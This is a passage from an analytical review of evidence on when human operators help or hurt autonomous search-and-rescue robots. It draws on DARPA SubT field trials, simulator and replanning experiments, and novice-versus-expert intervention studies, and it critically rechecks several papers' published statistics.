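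The fixed order could have biased the scores in either direction. Operators had to direct the robots before they knew the course, which may have made the operators look less useful than they would be at a familiar site. Any fault the engineers fixed after the first mission would have helped the solo robots. On the other hand, the operators grew more willing to leave the robots alone after watching them, so the directed missions on the third day were closer to solo ones than those on the first day. Reversing the order for half the pairs would have balanced most of these effects.

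The small courses may also have hidden some of the operators' value. The robots working alone found at least 13 of the 16 artifacts in five of their six missions, so an operator had little room to improve on them. The CSIRO team scored 23 out of 40 in the 2021 final, where there was far more left to find, so redirecting a robot well could have helped more. A result from two experts also does not carry over to a fire officer who has only recently learned the controls.

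### Five interventions in the 2021 final

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third in the final with 18 of the 40 artifacts, using two Spots and two wheeled Husky robots. Biggie and Heckman's *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* lists every time the supervisor stepped in, except for the manual launches at the start. This list gives a closer view of what single interventions can achieve.

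| Length | Robot | What the supervisor wanted | Why the robot hadn't done it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | One Spot | To enter a narrow cave passage | Its planner kept too wide a margin from the walls | Succeeded |
| 598 s | The other Spot | To get through a foggy tunnel | Its planner expected little new map there | Succeeded |
| 24 s | One Husky | To keep it away from the course exit | The no-go zone around the exit was too small | Succeeded |
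| 200 s | The Spot from the narrow cave | To walk down a staircase | Its software recognised only stairs going up | Failed |
| 21 s | The other Husky | To keep it away from the course exit | The no-go zone around the exit was too small | Succeeded |

Interventions took up 18 minutes, or 30 per cent, of Biggie and Heckman's hour-long run, although the two stress that there were "only" five. Most of that time was spent on the cave and the fog. CSIRO's operators drove by hand for about two minutes of each half-hour mission.

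The narrow cave was passable, but the planner treated it as blocked. A planner like MARBLE's grows a branching set of possible paths through the map and discards any that would bring the robot too close to an object. The team sets that distance with a number called the robot radius. Before the final, it had chosen a cautious value to reduce the risk of a robot falling over, which left no acceptable path into the passage. About three minutes into the run, the supervisor drove the Spot in by hand. The map showed that the passage was near the start of a corridor, so there was probably more to explore behind it, and caves often open out after a narrow section.

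The planner found paths in the fog but ranked them too low for the Spot to take. It ranks paths by volumetric gain, the amount of unmapped space that a robot can expect to add to the map by following them. After 22 minutes, the team's map had stopped growing and that Spot had few other places to go. The supervisor decided to risk the robot, since the other three could carry on without it. The Spot's mapping and navigation worked in the fog, and it went on exploring on the far side.

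Biggie and Heckman point out that the map grew markedly after both interventions. That growth alone is weak evidence that the interventions helped, because three other robots were exploring at the time. The planner settings provide better evidence. With the radius unchanged, the Spot could not enter the narrow cave, so anything it mapped beyond the entrance during the run depended on the supervisor, unless another route led there. Few field interventions allow such a firm guess about what would have happened without them. The effect of the intervention in the fog is less certain, because a robot that has exhausted its better paths may take a low-ranking one without help.

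The team also ran its software without a supervisor in DARPA's simulated version of the course. The simulated robots explored about as much of the urban section as the real ones, but considerably less of the tunnel and cave sections, where the supervisor had made the two important interventions. This is consistent with the interventions having mattered, but the comparison is weak because it uses only one simulated run and one real run. CSIRO's solo scores of 7 and 14 on the same course show how much two runs can differ by chance. Simulated fog, rock and radio also differ from the real things, so the gap could be due to the simulator as much as the missing supervisor. Running the simulation several times with the interventions and several times without them would have isolated their effect.

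Biggie and Heckman's analysis supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that human supervision is still critical to success in this kind of search. Four of the five interventions made up for settings that people had chosen before the run. The fifth, in which the robot lacked an ability, was the only one that failed. If the supervisor could have reduced the radius for one robot from the base station, that robot might have walked into the cave by itself, leaving the supervisor free to attend to the other three.

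It is less clear whether software could make such a change without a person. Biggie and Heckman argue that the software would need to identify what kind of place the robot was in and weigh the risk against the rest of the mission. They seem right about the cave, where the supervisor acted early on a hunch about what lay beyond. In the fog, the map had already stopped growing, which software can measure. A simpler rule, to accept more risk whenever the map stops growing, might have sent the Spot in.

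Other teams had trouble with narrow places too. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues report in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that Coordinated Robotics let its robots explore open areas by themselves, but in narrow ones had them follow the walls or left the driving to the supervisor. Counting CSIRO's Mission 6, three teams with different software had robots that needed special treatment, or a person, in tight spaces.

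### Field comparisons since the CSIRO trials

Research since then has mostly compared ways of involving an operator, without testing the robot alone. This approach isn't new. *I call shotgun!*, an older study of more than 100 novices on a real search task, found that teams did best when the robot drove and the person concentrated on the search, giving the robot only occasional directions. This agrees with the CSIRO team's preference for directed autonomy, but every condition included a person.

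The closest recent equivalent of a matched pair comes from a simulator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) replayed each of 40 moments from simulated exploration twice, once with an intervention and once with the robot carrying on alone. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with the intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), a modest but useful gain given that whole runs in the same set of tests covered roughly 190 to 230 square metres. Starting both versions from nearly the same state removes most of the luck that affects the CSIRO pairs. However, the operators were also simulated, using a model of how people had placed waypoints in an earlier experiment, and they responded instantly.

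The same researchers then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real Spot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions each. The Spot covered an average of 569 square metres with no alerts, 596 with alerts triggered by fixed rules, and 678 with alerts from software that had learned when to ask for help. Every session had a supervisor, so these figures don't measure what the Spot would have covered alone. They do suggest that an operator's value depends partly on the alerts, since changing only the alerts raised coverage by as much as 19 per cent. That is more than the 11 per cent that separated CSIRO's directed and solo teams, but the people, courses and robot numbers differed too much between the studies to compare them directly.

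The DARPA Triage Challenge might have provided more evidence, but its 2025 results include no assisted runs to compare with the autonomous ones. In this three-year competition, which began in 2023, drones and ground robots find casualties in simulated disasters and assess their injuries. DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, a page about the 2024 round, announced that all teams would have to operate with full autonomy the following year.

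Those results do show why a comparison would need matched runs. On DARPA's *Systems competition* page for 2025, a team called DART came first with 728 points, 536 from one run and 192 from the other. Another team, UAS-DTU, scored 109 and 278. If a team had an operator in only one run, researchers could easily mistake a difference between scenarios for the effect of the operator.

People can still monitor robots that are fully autonomous. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models (2025)* describes one team's screens, which show live video, a map and the progress of each assessment to support "safer and more informed operation of each robot". The team also used a separate screen at the October 2025 event to monitor all its robots together. These screens aren't evidence that anyone steered a robot during a scored run.

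The November 2026 final brought people back in a different role. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the two largest prizes went to the best teams in a championship round that combined humans and machines. According to DARPA's *Systems competition* page for the final, half of the final score depended on how quickly and accurately machines located and first assessed casualties. A further 20 per cent depended on how many severely injured casualties medics treated in time. The people whose work counted directly were therefore medics on the scene, and the score doesn't separate the contribution of anyone directing robots from a distance.

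Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the challenge with its own drones and three Spot robots. The scenario was a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements. This search was harder and more realistic than the Brisbane courses, but a winning score can't show how the same robots would have done with more or less direction.

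### Does the autonomy of 2021 still represent current robots?

The CSIRO and MARBLE results come from software that is now about five years old, and the best ground robots have improved since. One sign is that the single-robot outdoor missions in *SAFARI* needed almost no intervention. Off-road driving has also improved. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that DARPA has finished RACER, its research programme on off-road autonomy, and is handing the technology to the US Army, the Marine Corps and private companies. In the programme's final experiment, its vehicles adapted to unfamiliar terrain. But crossing rough ground is only part of a search. MARBLE's Spot was capable of crossing the narrow cave in 2021, but its planner's restrictions prevented it from trying.

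Deciding whether a gap is worth the risk requires the scene understanding that Biggie and Heckman found missing. AI models that interpret images have improved greatly since their robots ran, and the triage team with the operator screens already combines such models with its robots' sensors to assess casualties. But deciding whether to send a robot through a tight gap is a different task, and none of these field comparisons tests how well a current model would do it.

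The old results are less dated than their age suggests, at least at CSIRO. The Spot robot in the 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues still ran the exploration software that the team had developed for the underground competition. Before inviting participants, the researchers sent the robot out alone to find where it struggled. The test area included tight passages and places where its navigation locked up or it went back and forth without exploring anything new. Operators in the Brisbane trials would have recognised most of these problems.

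The robots that rescue services can buy may be further behind. *Lessons from the Field (2026)*, a case study of robots at a real industrial emergency, describes a significant gap between commercial and research robots in functions such as supervised exploration. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search (2026)* adds that ground robots still play a limited part in real urban searches despite better autonomy, partly because of legal responsibility and the need for plans that an agency can check afterwards. A crew whose commercial robot has to be driven everywhere doesn't yet have the level of autonomy that the solo robots in Brisbane had.

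## How can an intervention make performance worse?

The Brisbane totals combine the effects of all the operators' commands, so they can show a benefit even if some commands did harm. Driving a robot by hand can damage it on ground that its own software would have avoided or crossed slowly, and it takes the operator's attention away from the rest of the team. Frequent new orders can disrupt a working plan, and a slow radio link makes manual driving clumsier. The evidence for damage and lost attention comes mainly from operators' recollections. Experiments on frequent replanning used simulated aircraft and a simulated boat, not ground robots.

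### Driving on ground the operator can't judge

The clearest account of damage is the CSIRO cave run in which the robots rolled over. One operator told Robinson and colleagues that "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware", blaming the takeover rather than the cave. Robinson and colleagues publish no logs of the run, and the operator's quoted remarks don't mention how steep the ground was, how fast the robots were going or what the drivers could see.

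The operator's poor knowledge of the ground is still a likely explanation. A robot navigating autonomously measures the shape of the ground with a laser scanner and plans its path to suit. An operator who takes over with a joystick chooses the path himself, often judging slopes from a flat picture on a screen. Manual control also removes the software's speed limit. CSIRO's operators considered this an advantage when they were short of time, but on a sloping cave floor the limit may be what keeps the robot upright.

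The operators knew they could miss dangers. One said there were places where he "would not have adequate situation awareness" to protect a robot, and asked for a display that would warn him about dangerous ground. Another said he had no direct way of knowing when a robot's motor failed. He found out when he next checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

In the Brisbane playground, the operator judged the danger better than the robots did, but only because he already knew about the rocks. Operators rarely know the hazards of an unmapped cave or a collapsed building in advance, so manual driving is most likely to do damage in such places, which are also where rescuers most need robots.

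Damage also costs more than delay, because a slow robot can still finish its job but CSIRO's robots couldn't get up after a fall. Suppose that a takeover saves $m$ minutes of one robot's time but adds a probability $p$ of losing it for the remaining $T$ minutes. Counting only that robot's working time, the takeover is worthwhile if

$$m > pT.$$

Saving one minute justifies at most an extra 4 per cent risk of losing the robot when 25 minutes are left, and at most 20 per cent when five minutes are left. This gives some support to the CSIRO operator who drove more freely near the end of a mission, although the calculation leaves out the cost of repairs.

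### Attention taken from everything else

The operator who said that he could do nothing else while holding the joystick could not attend to the other robots or the queue of detections during that time. The log of that mission, the seventh, contains a possible example. Between about 12 and 15½ minutes into the mission, the robots made six detections that later counted, but the operator looked at none of them until 17 minutes had passed. He said that one blocked entrance had needed "a lot of manual intervention", but he can't have spent the whole gap on the joystick, because no mission included much more than three minutes of teleoperation. He may have been placing waypoints, or checking false alarms, which the published log leaves out.

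Operators can also lose track of detections when they are only watching. After the last mission, in which the robots worked alone, an operator admitted reporting some artifacts late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things". Part of the delay in directed missions may therefore come from watching several robots rather than from steering them.

Driving even one robot can distract operators from the search. Laursen's *Robot to Human* describes a trial in Montelibretti, Italy, in which teams of firefighters sent a ground robot into a smoke-filled road tunnel littered with motorcycles, cars and pallets. The robot could get through the wreckage by itself while people watched its video for victims, but the firefighters usually took manual control once it was a few metres inside. Geert-Jan Kruijff, an artificial intelligence researcher who consulted on the trial, thought they were micromanaging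 the robot when they should have been looking for victims.

Recordings from the trial showed signs of stress. The person driving spoke at a higher pitch, and members of some teams interfered with each other's radio messages. The smoke and wreckage could also have caused some of this stress. Laursen doesn't count the victims that drivers missed, and he accepts that the drivers may have improved the robot's performance. The trial is good evidence that people take over when they don't have to, but it doesn't show how this affected the search.

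Stress may make interventions worse. One CSIRO operator said his stress rose when the robots misbehaved, and he thought this made him perform less well. If he was right, operators are most likely to take over when they are least able to drive well. A hurried takeover that gets a robot into trouble would then add to the stress.

### Too many changes to a working plan

A robot sent to a distant passage usually gains little until it arrives, so an operator who redirects it halfway may waste the trip. Redirecting it can still be right. In one Brisbane mission, an operator sent two robots towards the same area, then partway there sent one back to the tunnel, which he thought might otherwise have gone partly unexplored. But an operator who keeps changing the plan can leave the robots travelling between jobs without finishing them.

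Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how the rate of replanning affects one person in charge of several simulated vehicles in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-one people each supervised two unarmed drones, one armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles had to search an area for moving targets, track those they found and destroy the hostile ones.

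The vehicles bid for tasks, much as CSIRO's robots do. The operator approved the list of tasks they could bid for but didn't steer the vehicles. At fixed intervals, a green light and a sound signalled that the planning software had a better schedule. The operator could then open a screen that compared it with the current schedule, and accept it, change it or keep the old one. The vehicles followed the last approved plan until the operator approved a new one. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in varied order, with a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, so there were about twenty prompts in the fastest session and five in the slowest.

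Cummings, Clare and Hart found that prompting operators to replan rapidly could raise workload enough to make the whole system perform worse. They also found poor performance among operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative. The first finding is stronger evidence of harm because the researchers set the timing of the prompts. The operators who ignored them chose to do so, and may have differed from the others in skill or attitude. Many of the weaker performers already disliked unmanned aircraft.

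Overload may not be the only reason that frequent replanning hurts. In the study by How and his co-authors, the nine people who responded to the prompts as instructed searched significantly less of the area with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. Yet they were busy only about 44 per cent of the time on average, and earlier research had found that performance drops when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

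A second part of the experiment suggests another explanation. One operator did 27 sessions, accepting every proposed plan almost at once and adding no ideas. The vehicles still searched a larger area as the prompts became less frequent. The researchers explain that the vehicles searched for new targets only in their spare time. They received other jobs, such as tracking a known target, only when the operator approved a new plan, so longer intervals between prompts left them more time to search. Frequent approval may therefore have replaced some searching with other useful work. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the overall effect of the interval on area searched was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed the nine people and the always-accepting operator together.

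In the same comparison, the nine people changed about 30 per cent of the software's proposed plans and found up to 50 per cent more targets than the operator who accepted everything. They did better at every prompt interval, including the shortest. But they were the best performers among the 31, and the operator they were compared with was a single person who had agreed never to use judgement. The 50 per cent is therefore a better guide to what a good operator can add than to what an average one does. The nine made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed, both of which the software handled well by itself.

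### What happened when operators could set the pace

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, used the same simulator but gave people a dial to set how often prompts appeared. Twenty-nine people each did three 15-minute sessions. The starting interval between prompts was 30, 45 or 120 seconds, in varied order. People could change it to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but usually stayed fairly close to the starting value.

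| Measure | Effect of the starting interval |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Fewest when prompts started at 30 seconds (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent tracking targets | Least when prompts started at 30 seconds (p < 0.001) |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most when prompts started at 45 seconds (p < 0.001) |
| Area searched | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |
| How often people looked at a new plan | No significant difference (p = 0.47) |
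| Share of time people were busy | No significant difference (p = 0.32) |

The results support the earlier warning about frequent prompts, but they don't show that frequent replanning caused the harm. People looked at new plans about equally often, and were about equally busy, whatever interval they started with. The prompts may have done harm by interrupting people, since half of those who started with a prompt every 30 seconds kept their average interval at 30 seconds or less. However, Clare and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average interval people chose and any measure of performance.

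The scenarios may also have differed in difficulty. Each session used a different one, and the researchers describe them as similarly difficult but don't say how they matched them to starting intervals. If the 30-second sessions often used a scenario with targets that were harder to find, that would explain why performance fell while people's behaviour barely changed. The very small p-values don't rule this out, and they come from a test that treats all 87 sessions as independent, although each person contributed three.

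*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) appears to be an earlier account of this experiment. It reports that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. Whether that counts as harm depends on the mission. Similarly, a ground team that keeps redirecting robots to new leads might confirm some artifacts sooner but leave more of the tunnels unexplored.

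These results apply only loosely to underground search. CSIRO's robots revise their own plans without waiting for approval, so their operators don't face a prompt every 30 seconds. Ground robots also have to go round obstacles that a drone can fly over, so each change of destination probably adds more travel. The experiments apply more directly to systems that repeatedly prompt the operator for decisions. A system that can change the level of autonomy itself adds another risk, because the software and the operator may keep reversing each other's changes.

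### Delay, lost signals and a tangled cable

A delay between the robot and the operator affects manual driving at every moment. The operator sees where the robot was when it sent the picture, takes time to react and then sends a command that also arrives late. If the robot travels at speed $v$, the distance it covers between meeting a hazard and receiving the correction is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{command}}).$$

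If a robot moves at one metre per second, its operator reacts in half a second and the communication delay is a quarter of a second in each direction, the robot travels one metre before it responds. With a delay of one second in each direction, it travels 2.5 metres, which is enough to carry it past a doorway or over the edge of a ditch. The operator can compensate by driving slowly, but then loses the speed that made the joystick attractive.

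Software on the robot avoids both radio delays because the sensing and steering happen on board. A waypoint avoids most of the problem because it has to arrive only once. The vehicles in the planning experiments could carry on with an approved plan if they lost contact with the operator. A poor link is therefore a good reason to avoid the joystick, but a weaker reason to avoid intervening altogether.

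Measuring the effect of delay on a search would require the same operators to drive the same course with different amounts of delay. The Brisbane trials couldn't provide this comparison because their relays were already in place. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) reports observations of 20 of the 23 teams at a 2015 competition in which humanoid robots carried out disaster-response tasks over deliberately degraded communications. Teams tended to do better when their methods balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors. This is consistent with leaving the robot in charge of movements that a distant person controls badly. But all the teams had degraded communications, so differences between them can't show how much the poor link hurt performance.

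Poor communications can also hurt autonomous robots. One CSIRO operator said a relay that failed to come online could explain why a robot couldn't go somewhere or why its planning didn't work. Robots that share maps and divide up jobs depend on messages from each other. A lost link makes manual driving impossible, but the robot may not do well alone either.

A network cable can replace the radio, but the robot can get caught on it. Laursen reports that after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, a driver refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and tangled the robot in its own cable. He wrote the story for *IEEE Spectrum*, an established engineering magazine, but the published excerpt doesn't identify the robot or any witness. Without a first-hand account, it's hard to conclude that the refusal caused the tangle. The navigation software might have snagged the cable too, because software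 that avoids walls and rubble may not account for a cable behind the robot.

### Do operators cause most robot failures?

Robinson and colleagues write that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures, but this doesn't show that taking over usually makes a robot less safe. They cite two earlier works for the figure, but don't say which robots or years it covers or what counts as a contribution. "Contribute" is also a weaker claim than "cause", since a single fall can involve a driver's mistake, a worn motor and a loose rock.

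Even a precise share of failures wouldn't show whether operators or software drive more safely, because it leaves out how long each of them was driving. Write $f$ for the share of failures that happen under manual control and $q$ for the share of running time under manual control. The failure rate under manual control, divided by the rate under autonomy, is

$$\frac{f/q}{(1-f)/(1-q)}.$$

Comparing the failure rates of manual control and autonomy requires knowing how long the robots ran in each mode. If half of all failures happen under manual control, its failure rate is one-ninth of autonomy's when people drive 90 per cent of the time, but nine times autonomy's when they drive 10 per cent. A fleet that people drive all the time has no autonomous failure rate to compare. Figures from older rescue robots, which people mostly drove by hand, would therefore be little help in deciding whether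 a modern operator should take over.

It can also be hard to tell which failures a person caused. In Mission 8, while the operator was only watching, a robot entered a staging area that the crew had meant to close off. An operator recalled that a Spot had walked onto another Spot during that mission. He said the moving robot wasn't at fault, because people had left the other one where it could be reached. This was a human error, but nobody had intervened, so counting it with driving mistakes would make takeovers look more dangerous than they are.

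The CSIRO safety record doesn't separate these causes either. Two events occurred in the directed missions, at the steep ramp and the ditch, but Robinson and colleagues don't say whether the operator had sent the robot there or it was following its own plan.

### Which evidence survives the obvious objection?

A bad outcome after a takeover may not show that the intervention hurt performance, because operators take over when a robot is already in trouble, and some takeovers will end badly however well people drive. This objection applies to the cave rollover, even though the operator had no obvious reason to blame himself unfairly. Similarly, a difficult stretch of wreckage in the Italian tunnel could have caused both the stress and the takeover.

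The same problem can distort evidence in favour of intervention. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) reports that in a simulated search with 24 robots, people who rarely drove the robots found the fewest victims, while those who drove most did no better than those in between. But the participants chose how much to drive, so those who rarely drove may have been less skilled or less attentive.

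The objection mostly doesn't apply to the planning experiments, because the researchers set the prompts before anyone knew how the session would go. These experiments are the best evidence in this section that asking an operator to reconsider a plan too often can hurt performance, though the experiment with the dial leaves the reason unclear. The researchers didn't test joystick driving.

The simulator replays by Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem more directly, because each waypoint had a matching run without one. Some of the novices' waypoints reduced the ground covered, so a single badly chosen waypoint can reduce performance even without a rollover, a slow radio or a second robot to neglect.

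## Do experienced operators step in at better moments than novices?

Experienced operators probably do step in at better moments than novices, but the most direct evidence comes from only five experienced operators in the 2026 simulator experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues. Novices in that experiment stepped in earlier and gained less from doing so. The CSIRO field trials don't allow a comparison because both of their operators were experts.

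### Giving everyone the same robot to watch

The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each could place one waypoint in each of the four tunnel layouts. The waypoint specified a position and the direction the robot should face. The researchers compared the ground the robot then covered with what it covered alone.

Field runs rarely allow this comparison. Robinson and colleagues could use CSIRO's cave logs to see what the robots found after an intervention, but they couldn't return the robots to the same moment and let them continue without it. Field runs also give each operator a different problem, because two robots on the same course soon end up in different places. In the simulator, any difference in when people acted on a given layout came from the people.

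The experiment can compare when people stepped in, but it can't show whether experienced operators are better at leaving a robot alone for a whole run. The statistical analysis covers 108 responses, four from each person, so everyone seems to have intervened in every layout.

### Acting early and aiming badly

Novices tended to place their waypoint early, often in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping. The intermediate and experienced groups usually waited until the robot had run into an obstacle, so their interventions came closer to the point where it failed. One experienced operator said they had given the robot enough time to explore by itself and intervened only because its navigation was inefficient.

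Most operators, whatever their experience, put the waypoint near the robot. Experienced operators aimed the robot away from where it was failing. Novices and intermediates often chose the wrong direction, which led to slow recoveries and unnecessary detours. In the first layout, they sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising that it would struggle there.

Choosing the moment and choosing the waypoint are separate skills, and the area covered afterwards reflects both. A novice's poor result could come from acting too soon, aiming badly or both. The intermediate operators waited like the experienced ones but often aimed like the novices. Jiang and colleagues report that the intermediates still covered more ground than the novices, which suggests that waiting helped by itself. The experienced group did slightly better than the intermediates (p = 0.05), and better aim could explain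 that. The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers could test the effect of timing directly by rerunning the simulation with each novice's intervention moved to the moment an experienced operator chose, and the waypoint still aimed the way the novice aimed.

Waiting longer isn't always right. After the first layout, a novice said they could have acted sooner because the robot hadn't moved for some time. After the second, the experienced operator who had spoken of giving the robot time, and whose remarks are the paper's main illustration of expert patience, suspected they had stepped in too soon. They thought that with more patience they would have seen the robot return to the most efficient task.

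In the first, second and fourth layouts, robots generally did better with intervention than alone, and those with experienced operators covered the most ground. Across all four layouts, the robots that novices redirected did not cover significantly more or less ground than the robot alone (p = 0.13), though novices may still have modestly helped or hurt coverage.

### How well do the statistics hold up?

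Jiang and colleagues tested these differences with analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. This gives a number called $F$, and a larger $F$ is stronger evidence of a real difference. How large $F$ must be to be convincing depends partly on the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent measurements left for estimating ordinary variation.

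The paper gives this number as 96, which is the 108 responses minus the 12 averages for three groups in four layouts. That calculation treats one person's four responses as if they came from four different people. But expertise belongs to the person, and there were only 27 people in three groups, so a test of expertise should use 24. It should also allow for habit, since someone who acts early in one layout may act early in all of them. If $r$ is the correlation between one person's responses, the corrected value is roughly

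$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{F}{1+3r},$$

and it has to exceed 3.40 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

For timing, the printed $F$ of 5.35 exceeds the significance threshold as long as $r$ is below about 0.19. For waypoint placement, the printed $F$ of 3.40 is right at the threshold even if people have no habits ($r = 0$), which is unlikely because some people are surely more patient than others. The difference in timing is therefore suggestive, and the evidence for a difference in placement is weaker than the published p-value of 0.037 implies.

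The printed table also has several $F$ values that don't match those recomputed from the sums of squares beside them, which measure how much variation each factor accounts for.

| Measure | Factor | Printed $F$ | $F$ from the printed sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Expertise | 5.35 | 5.63 |
| Waypoint placement | Layout | 35.97 | 11.73 |
| Waypoint placement | Expertise | 3.40 | 3.69 |
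| Waypoint placement | Expertise and layout combined | 0.12 | 4.10 |
| Area covered | Layout | 38.42 | 0.25 |
| Area covered | Group, including the robot alone | 2.97 | 0.02 |

Most of these look like copying errors. The figures for area covered are consistent if the residual sum of squares is about 2.3 million, but the table gives 351 million. The mismatch on placement could matter more, because a value of 4.10 for expertise and layout combined would mean that the gap between novices and experienced operators changed between tunnels, whereas 0.12 means it hardly changed. The effect size in the same row fits a sum of squares of 16.29 much better than the printed 1116.29, so a misprint is again likely, though only the original data could confirm it.

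One inconsistency is harder to explain as a copying error. Jiang and colleagues report that the experienced and intermediate groups covered more ground than both the novices and the robot alone (p < 0.001). But with four groups and an overall $F$ of 2.97, the squared $t$ value for a comparison between any two groups can be at most $3 \times 2.97 = 8.91$. The p-value would then be at least about 0.004, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The reported values must come from a different analysis or be wrong. The overall result is also fragile, because an $F$ of 2.97 just misses significance if each person, rather than each response, counts as one observation.

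The finding that novices stepped in earlier holds up best under these checks. It passes a stricter test if individual habits had only a weak effect, and it matches the robot's recorded positions when they stepped in. It is plausible that experienced operators aim better, since the researchers could see where the waypoints pointed, but only five people placed those waypoints. The claim that experienced operators cover more ground needs reanalysis before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

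There is much stronger evidence for an effect of the layout of the robot's surroundings. With the other factors set aside, layout accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in area covered, and operator group for about 9 per cent.

### The layout where the robot did better alone

In the third layout (Scenario 3 in the paper), the untouched robot covered more ground than the human groups' robots. It met no serious difficulty until near the end of the mission, when it came to a junction and took a longer tunnel it had already been through instead of a shorter, unexplored area. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake.

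Most of the others had presumably used their waypoint by then, while the robot was doing well enough. Intervening at that stage could improve little and could easily send the robot on a detour. Having only one waypoint made this worse, because a person who acted too soon had none left for the junction. An operator with unlimited waypoints might have made up for a small early loss at the end.

The mistake was also hard to spot. Participants said they watched for a robot that had stopped, and for walls, narrow passages and dead ends. At the junction, the robot was moving freely down an open tunnel, so none of those signs would have appeared. A person had to remember where the robot had been and notice what it was leaving out. CSIRO's operators in Brisbane made this kind of judgement when they complained that robots kept returning to areas they had already covered, but those operators knew their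 maps well and had practised over many runs.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that autonomy can do better than human intervention when the task suits the robot's programming, but their evidence is weak. Their analysis of area seems to contain 112 measurements, which fits 108 from people and one run of the robot alone in each layout. If the simulated robot would behave differently on a second run, part of the gap between it and the people could be luck. The test for whether the groups' ranking changed between layouts also found no significant change (p = 0.54). Stepping in early plausibly did not help a robot that wasn't in trouble, but repeated runs would be needed to establish how much it hurt.

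### Confidence is a poor guide to skill

Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8. The intermediate group averaged 4.17. These figures cover 19 people and exclude four novices and four intermediates who gave incomplete answers.

Here too the published test doesn't match the data. Jiang and colleagues report an $F$ of 23.29, but their averages, standard deviations and group sizes give about 9. That is still significant (p ≈ 0.002), so the finding that intermediates were less confident holds. It would not hold if the four missing intermediates were much more confident than the seven who answered, and nobody can check that.

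The researchers suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities. Group averages are only indirect evidence of this, because they don't show whether the most confident novices were the ones whose waypoints failed. Still, the figures suggest that a team leader who gave the controls to whoever sounded most confident could as easily pick a novice as an expert. The leader would also tend to pass over people with some experience, who had learned to wait, at least in this experiment.

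The intermediate group may have had low confidence because they knew enough to see how a waypoint could go wrong. The researchers offer this sensible explanation too, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

### Most people wanted the robot to ask

After the experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked participants whether they would help a robot that asked for it. All said yes except two, who had no preference. Asked how help should start, most wanted the robot to make an explicit request. The paper reports χ² = 12.67 for this question, with three options and 27 people. If the researchers tested against an even split, the answers must have divided either 17, 8 and 2 or 16, 10 and 1, so 16 or 17 people chose an explicit request.

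The paper also reports that novices especially wanted the robot to ask them to step in, while more experienced people were more willing to do so unasked. However, expertise had no significant effect on the answers, and with five experienced operators, the study could have detected only a very large difference. The participants were also describing what they thought they would like, since the robot they had watched never asked for anything.

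### Other comparisons of novices and experts

A virtual-reality experiment with drones found a similar pattern. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues had eight novices and eight experienced video-game players (at least 1,000 hours of play) collect treasure in a simulated city while adversaries chased them. Three drones helped by marking people on a small map. In different five-minute rounds, participants drew a path for each drone, shaded areas for the drones to cover, let the drones choose for themselves, or shaded areas that the software combined with its own priorities. They also played without drones.

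Novices scored best when the drones ran themselves, and significantly better than when they had to draw paths (p = 0.04). Experienced players scored slightly better with shared control, but the differences between their conditions were not significant (p = 0.07). Popović and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement depends on the operator's skill. The paper reports p = 0.017 for the key test of that claim, but the test statistic printed with it corresponds to p = 0.066. One of the two must be wrong, and if the statistic is right, the evidence for the conclusion is only suggestive.

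The novices' preferences didn't match their scores. Nearly everyone preferred shading areas for the drones, and only one novice preferred giving no input. The confidence ratings in the tunnels were a similarly poor guide to what worked for novices. The comparison with ground robots is loose because these players also had to run and hide, and autonomous drones may have helped novices mostly by leaving them free to play the game.

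Experience also affects how well a takeover goes. *Operator Expertise in Bilateral Teleoperation*, a study of people directly controlling a robotic manipulator, found that experienced operators worked faster and more smoothly and made fewer errors. They kept this up as the tasks got harder, while the novices' performance dropped sharply. Participants did not choose when to take control, but the findings still matter for timing because the result of stepping in, $Y_1$, depends on the operator, while the result of leaving the robot alone, $Y_0$, does not. It can therefore be worthwhile for an expert to take over a stalled robot that a novice should leave alone. Novices should wait for clearer signs of trouble than experts do, but in the tunnel experiment they did the opposite.

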